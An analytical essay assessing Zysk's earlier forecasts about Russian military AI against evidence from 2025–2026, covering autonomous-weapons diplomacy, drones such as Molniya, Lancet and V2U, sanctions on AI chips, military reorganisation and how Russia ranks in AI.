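Zysk does not claim that a stronger motive would give Russia more chips or engineers. By 2024 she expected Russia to concentrate on selected military uses that might bring an advantage quickly. That would fit Russia's budgets, in which broad civilian plans shrank while defence spending rose.

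### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after launch. Russia officially holds that losing "meaningful human control" over such weapons would be unacceptable. But its diplomats argue that nobody could set criteria for "meaningful" without politicising the question. Without criteria, it is very hard to show that any particular weapon lacks such control.

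In July 2022 Russia's mission in Geneva went further and described the advantages of these weapons. It argued that machines do not panic or seek revenge, and that greater accuracy could spare civilians. Zysk found the last argument shallow, given Russia's systematic attacks on civilians in Ukraine.

Russia has consistently opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the UN talks, it called existing law "sufficient" and saw no need to adapt it. In its 2024 submission, it said the best place to discuss these weapons was the existing forum in Geneva, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus and so lets Russia block any outcome it dislikes.

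Russia has also used procedure to its advantage at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for new rules, reports in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) that on the last day of the May 2023 session, the meeting expelled observer states, international organisations and civil society at Russia's insistence. The remaining delegates agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which adds very little to existing law.

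Russia's position has been stable since. In its 2025 submission, it cited the 2022 concept for AI weapons as one of the steps it had taken to observe humanitarian law. In June 2026, it still referred other states to that submission for its principles (Russian Federation, 2026).

Zysk thinks Russia resists limits partly because they could slow its own development. Russia adopted an AI ethics code in 2021, but it consists of recommendations and applies only to civilian systems. She concluded, as she had in 2020, that ethics would probably not constrain Russian military AI much. She also discussed the subject in *Why military AI development is a necessity not a choice* (2023), an episode of the podcast This Means War. The programme's summary describes the lack of ethical limits as perhaps the most worrying part.

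Bendett reads the military debate somewhat differently. In Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, he found that the defence ministry's public statements presented AI as a tool for collecting and analysing data, with a human making the final decision. In the CNAS report, he added that Russian military writers expected machines to replace people eventually but wanted humans firmly in control for now. The two accounts can both be true, because an army may keep people in control while it does not yet trust its machines, and its diplomats may meanwhile make sure that no treaty prevents it from giving those machines more control later. By April 2026, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* described Russia as moving step by step towards autonomous decisions near the front line.

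### What she kept and what she changed

In 2023 Zysk maintained most of her 2020 assessment. She still considered Russia unlikely to become a global leader in AI, described its progress as incremental and expected AI to serve as a force multiplier. She repeated that the armed forces would benefit fully from technology only if they adapted their doctrine to it. The Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies lists a commentary she wrote that year for RUSI, a British defence institute, titled "Struggling, Not Crumbling".

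In 2020 Zysk wrote that AI was already having an operational effect. In 2023 she wrote that Russia had deployed few AI-enabled systems and that its military AI was at an early stage of maturity. This was a considerable retreat from her earlier view, and it was justified because her earlier examples had mostly been automation rather than AI.

Zysk now explained the Russian distinction between automation and "intellectualization" herself, but she did not apply it consistently. Her 2023 list of AI programmes again includes the drones that imitate phone masts. Under cyber operations, she includes about 800 Russian attacks in the first five weeks of the invasion without showing that AI played a part in any of them. The deepfake video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender is a better example because it did involve machine learning, though such a video is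 very different from a weapon that finds its own targets.

She also changed her mind about the army's ability to learn. The first year of the war had shown how conservative Russian military institutions remained, but by 2024 she saw clear signs that they could adapt, although they had been slow to start.

Bendett agreed with Zysk that Russia would lag behind the United States and China, but he was more cautious about whether it had used AI in battle. Zysk wrote in 2023 that Russia had reportedly used AI-enabled systems in Ukraine, and in 2024 she cited the Lancet-3, an attack drone supposedly able to find and destroy a target without human guidance. Bendett thought it difficult to tell whether the defence ministry had used AI-enabled weapons there, particularly because Russia released less information after the invasion. His position is safer for those years, because a manufacturer's description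 of what a drone can do is poor evidence of how soldiers use it.

Zysk and Bendett also drew different lessons from Russia's weakness. Zysk saw it mainly as a reason for Moscow to invest in AI. Bendett worried that as Russia fell further behind, it would feel more vulnerable and might accept more risk in how it used AI, which could make the technology more dangerous even if it didn't improve.

Mathieu Boulègue grew more pessimistic about Russian industry than either of them. In the 2021 Chatham House report, he wrote that Russian military technology only needed to be "good enough" to deny stronger rivals their advantage. In *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (2025), he thought "good enough" was the most Russia could hope for.

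## Russian military AI in 2025 and 2026, measured against the article

Much of the evidence about Russian military AI now comes from drones that Ukrainians shot down or found in pieces. Zysk had no such evidence in 2020. The fullest study to use it is Kateryna Bondar's April 2026 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Bondar compared Russian policy documents and officials' statements with more than 150 Telegram channels, some of them closed, in which Russian engineers and volunteers discuss their work. She also interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, consulted foreign specialists on the Russian army and analysed Ukrainian military intelligence's database of recovered parts. These sources are biased in different ways. Russian manufacturers exaggerate what their drones can do, while engineers complaining to each other about jamming have less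 reason to exaggerate. Ukraine wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in publicising Western chips in Russian weapons.

### A flagship company and a plywood drone

Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion combat drone, is a private company, but it depends on state contracts and works with a state aviation research institute. In 2021 it promised a combat drone called Grom, which would command a swarm of up to ten smaller aircraft that could reassign tasks among themselves in flight. In 2023 Kronshtadt turned to another manufacturer for swarm-control software, and in 2024 Grom was still in development.

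CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had ever used such a swarm, and its Ukrainian military contacts knew of none. This lack of evidence is significant because Russia has readily sent half-finished weapons into combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart downed Orions found ordinary American commercial parts and none of the advanced computing that onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025 Kronshtadt had lost a strategic investor, its subcontractors were suing it, and industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

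Volunteers and civilian engineers first built the Molniya in garages, as a cheap attack drone made of foam, plywood and commercial electronics. The first reports of its use in combat date from May 2024. The state then paid to expand production, and the company Sudoplatov took over manufacturing. The first model could fly 30–40 kilometres, and its twin-engined successor up to 80. According to Russian press figures repeated by CSIS, the first model cost about USD 300, against roughly USD 50,000 for the Lancet, and the newer one was launched about 2,200 times in September 2025, against 400 for the Lancet. The exact numbers are uncertain, but a plywood aircraft is much easier to produce in bulk than a Lancet.

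The standard Molniya has a simple homing system. An operator chooses a target through the drone's camera and locks on to it. If jamming cuts the connection, the software keeps tracking the target and steers the drone towards it. CSIS counts this as AI, but the system only follows a moving shape that contrasts with its background, and it cannot tell a tank from a tractor. By Burenok's standard, this is closer to automation than to "intellectualization". It is still very useful, because the drone can hit its target even if it is jammed in the last seconds of an attack.

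The Lancet, Zysk's 2024 example of AI in battle, also depends heavily on people. In the usual sequence, according to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone finds the target, the ground station selects it and the Lancet attacks. Its maker, ZALA Aero, credited a Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way.

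### How certain is it that V2U is autonomous?

V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40–60 kilometres. CSIS concludes that with V2U, Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. The strongest evidence is that the drones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have steered them or called them back. Those intercepted in June and July carried modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have communicated with them.

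The missing modem shows that no person chose the target during the flight, but it doesn't prove that the drone did, because a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator either. V2U carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer designed for robots, which is powerful enough to analyse video on board. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object-recognition network that the software company Ultralytics released in 2020. With a suitably trained network, the drone could search for vehicles or people and attack what it found. The drone therefore probably selects its own targets.

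The evidence from combat is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones chose targets and made decisions as a group. However, V2Us recovered in the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have intervened. The drones also have distinctive wing markings, which might let them recognise each other by camera and fly as a swarm. This explanation is a plausible guess, which CSIS itself describes as "inferential".

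### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. The drone that killed them was a Molniya carrying a Jetson Orin computer. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian experts could read the computer because it was unencrypted. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of objects it had been trained to attack.

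The experts believe that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to pick a target there, such as a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). If this account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, because it selected its final target after launch, but a person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", a phrase that leaves out the decision to attack the station.

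All three of these articles rely on the New York Times, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Nvidia identified the computers from photographs of two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. There is separate evidence that Russia was using such drones in the area. Three days before the attack, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reported a warning from a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas there on a large scale. Nearly all the technical evidence still comes from the Ukrainian side. The deaths are well established, and this drone probably chose its own target, though that is not proven.

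Autonomous target selection was probably still unusual. Meduza reports that until then, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to track targets an operator had already chosen. An older analysis in Riddle had predicted that autonomous combat drones would remain exceptional for a long time. That was reasonable for large, expensive aircraft, but it did not account for cheap computers that could make even a plywood drone autonomous.

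### Who did the innovating?

Outsiders invented Molniya and the state stepped in once it had proved effective in combat, the reverse of the top-down model Zysk had described. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly". In August 2025 the arms maker Kalashnikov agreed to work with Project Archangel, a volunteer network that trains drone pilots, to choose independent designs for mass production.

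Neither the FPI nor Era appears in CSIS's four case studies. They may have contributed to secret programmes, but they did not produce the drone that best shows how Russia adapted. CSIS does not identify the designers of V2U, Russia's most autonomous known drone, so it would be wrong to credit it to volunteers.

The war provided the external shock that Zysk had found largely missing in 2020. It made commanders more willing to accept ideas from outside and quickly showed engineers what worked. The state still controlled the money and decided which designs to expand. CSIS found that AI had worked best at companies that sold to both civilian and military customers, because they had more data and more chances to test their software. ZALA Aero, for example, appears to use the same software in its attack drones as in its drones that inspect energy infrastructure. This supports Zysk's argument that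 Russia needed closer ties between the army and commercial developers.

Corruption remains a problem. Furlong's *Arrests Of Top Figures In Russia's Drone Industry* reports fraud charges against senior figures in Russian drone companies, one of whom allegedly passed off Chinese drones as Russian. Officials had shown the companies' drones to Putin as examples of homegrown innovation. These are accusations, and Russian prosecutions can have political motives, but the charges are a good reason to distrust official figures for domestic production.

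### Did sanctions work?

As of January 2026, Ukraine's database listed more than 5,350 electronic components from Russian weapons. From these, CSIS picked out 705 drone components that it considered relevant to AI. The last column of the table is calculated from CSIS's percentages.

| Type of component | Number recovered | Share from US-based firms | Number from US-based firms |
|---|---|---|---|
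| Processors | 465 | 57% | about 264 |
| Memory | 122 | 69% | about 84 |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | about 45 |
| Total | 705 | 56% | about 393 |

The "AI-relevant" category is broad. Its sensors include gyroscopes and accelerometers, which almost any drone needs to fly steadily, and its processors include every type that could theoretically run AI software. CSIS acknowledges that finding such parts does not prove that a drone was autonomous. The sample also depends on which drones Ukraine recovered and examined.

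Chinese companies make less than 9% of these components, but China may still be the main route by which foreign parts reach Russia. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider. CSIS counted parts by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters, so an American chip that reached Russia through Hong Kong counts as American.

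Sanctions failed to keep small AI computers out of Russia. One such computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, costs a few hundred dollars and has many civilian uses, and the company says it cannot track every unit that resellers handle. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings dating it to March 2025, three years after Western governments sharply tightened their controls.

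Larger projects suffered more. CSIS lists sanctions among the causes of Kronshtadt's troubles, along with bureaucracy and long development times. Data centres are also harder to supply than drones because they need thousands of advanced processors, although Russia has obtained some. Reports in 2024 described servers with about USD 300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced components reaching Russia from India, partly through pharmaceutical companies. Zysk was right that Russia would remain dependent on foreign electronics, but this dependence held back cheap drones much less than complex projects.

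### Did the army adapt?

Russia's armed forces have changed their organisation considerably, which was one of Zysk's conditions for benefiting from new technology. In August 2024 the defence ministry founded Rubicon, an elite drone unit and training centre. It absorbed experienced volunteer units, and its pilots travel along the front to teach others. Ukrainian units reported abrupt changes in Russian tactics, including more attacks on the antennas and satellite terminals that their drone crews depend on.

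Belousov announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in December 2024. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) and CSIS both date the branch's official creation to November 2025. Citing the analyst Ireneusz Kulesza, Militarnyi also names eight brigades, most of them attached to military districts, and several others whose chain of command is still unclear. Colonel General Denis Lyamin has commanded the branch since 2026. The brigades suggest that the reform has gone well beyond an announcement, but the list doesn't show how well equipped or trained they are. CSIS found that some contract soldiers received only three weeks of training before going to the front.

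The ministry is also trying to make better use of combat data. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, it has built a service that gives developers footage of drone attacks for training AI models, and has written a standard for labelling the footage so that developers can use each other's work. A deputy defence minister said in October 2026 that more than 40 organisations had joined. Militarnyi relies on the ministry's own announcement, so the number is unverified, and nobody has shown that the service has improved a weapon. The idea is sensible, though, because Russia has a great deal of combat footage, and how well a target-recognition program works depends on the images used to train it.

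Doctrine is harder to judge than organisation. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) warn that debates in Russian military journals do not fully match how the armed forces prepare for war. Before 2022, many writers expected information technology and psychological pressure to decide future conflicts, but the invasion of Ukraine turned attention back to winning large conventional wars. The new brigades are therefore better evidence of change than the journal debates.

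As Zysk predicted, ethical objections have not visibly slowed any of this. CSIS notes that Russia kept developing V2U after it had caused civilian casualties. Militarnyi reports that Russia and the United States together removed a requirement from draft UN rules for a human to verify targets identified by AI. If so, Russia's resistance to such limits is less unusual than it was in 2020.

### Plans from the top

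The Russian government still favours central planning, despite the success of garage workshops. In November 2025 Putin called for a national headquarters to direct the use of AI across the country, with authority over individual ministries. In February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI by Decree No. 116. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex.

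In February 2025 a deputy prime minister said that Russia would not regulate AI by law for at least two years, but the government published a draft law 13 months later. It would require developers to build and train AI inside Russia and would give the security services a role in certifying it. If parliament adopts it, the law would take effect in September 2027. Because the draft exempts defence, civilian developers would face much stricter rules than military ones. That could weaken the companies that CSIS considers most successful, since they work in both markets.

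The updated national AI strategy, from February 2024, aims for 15,500 new AI specialists a year by 2030, compared with 3,048 in 2022. It also calls for Russia's computing capacity to grow almost fourteenfold, from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second). If the target refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, about 1,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips would meet it. The American company xAI was already operating a cluster of about 100,000 of them in 2024.

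### Two ways to rank Russia

Russia has little prospect of building the world's most capable general models with so little computing power. According to CSIS, it mostly adapts open-weight models from abroad, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. But the new commission's tasks include creating Russian language models, and Putin insists that defence must use only Russian AI. V2U doesn't meet that requirement because it uses an American computer and foreign recognition software.

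Russia therefore ranks far behind the United States and China in models and computing power, but much higher in battlefield use, because very few armies are known to have attacked with drones that choose their own targets. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, describes Russia as lagging in frontier models but becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war.

The two rankings differ partly because they involve different tasks. Training a leading general model takes an enormous data centre, while a small network that recognises fuel tanks can run on a computer that fits inside a drone. Russia also has combat footage, factories that can turn out cheap aircraft and commanders willing to try unreliable weapons, which a count of processors doesn't measure.

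The best reason to measure models and computing power is that a state with leading general models can apply them to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons design as well as drones. Russia can adapt foreign models only as long as foreign companies keep releasing good ones. The United States or China could also copy a drone like V2U far more easily than Russia could build a leading AI industry. But an army with excellent models may still take years to buy suitable drones and train people to use them. For that reason, CSIS urges the United States to learn from how Russia connects its developers, factories and training schools.

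Battlefield use is a more direct measure of what an army can do, especially under jamming, but it favours countries at war. China has had no comparable opportunity to show what its drones can do. Ukraine has had one, and is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, according to Meduza. Launch figures also don't show how many drones hit anything, and the best-known autonomous attack missed its intended target. A proper comparison would need hit rates for similar drones with and without AI, under the same jamming.

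Battlefield use is the more urgent measure for a country on Russia's border, because cheap drones could threaten it even if Russia never trains a leading language model. Computing power is a better guide to the long-term balance between Russia, China and the United States. Combining the two into one score would put Russia somewhere in the middle, understating the immediate danger to its neighbours and overstating its ability to compete with China and the United States.
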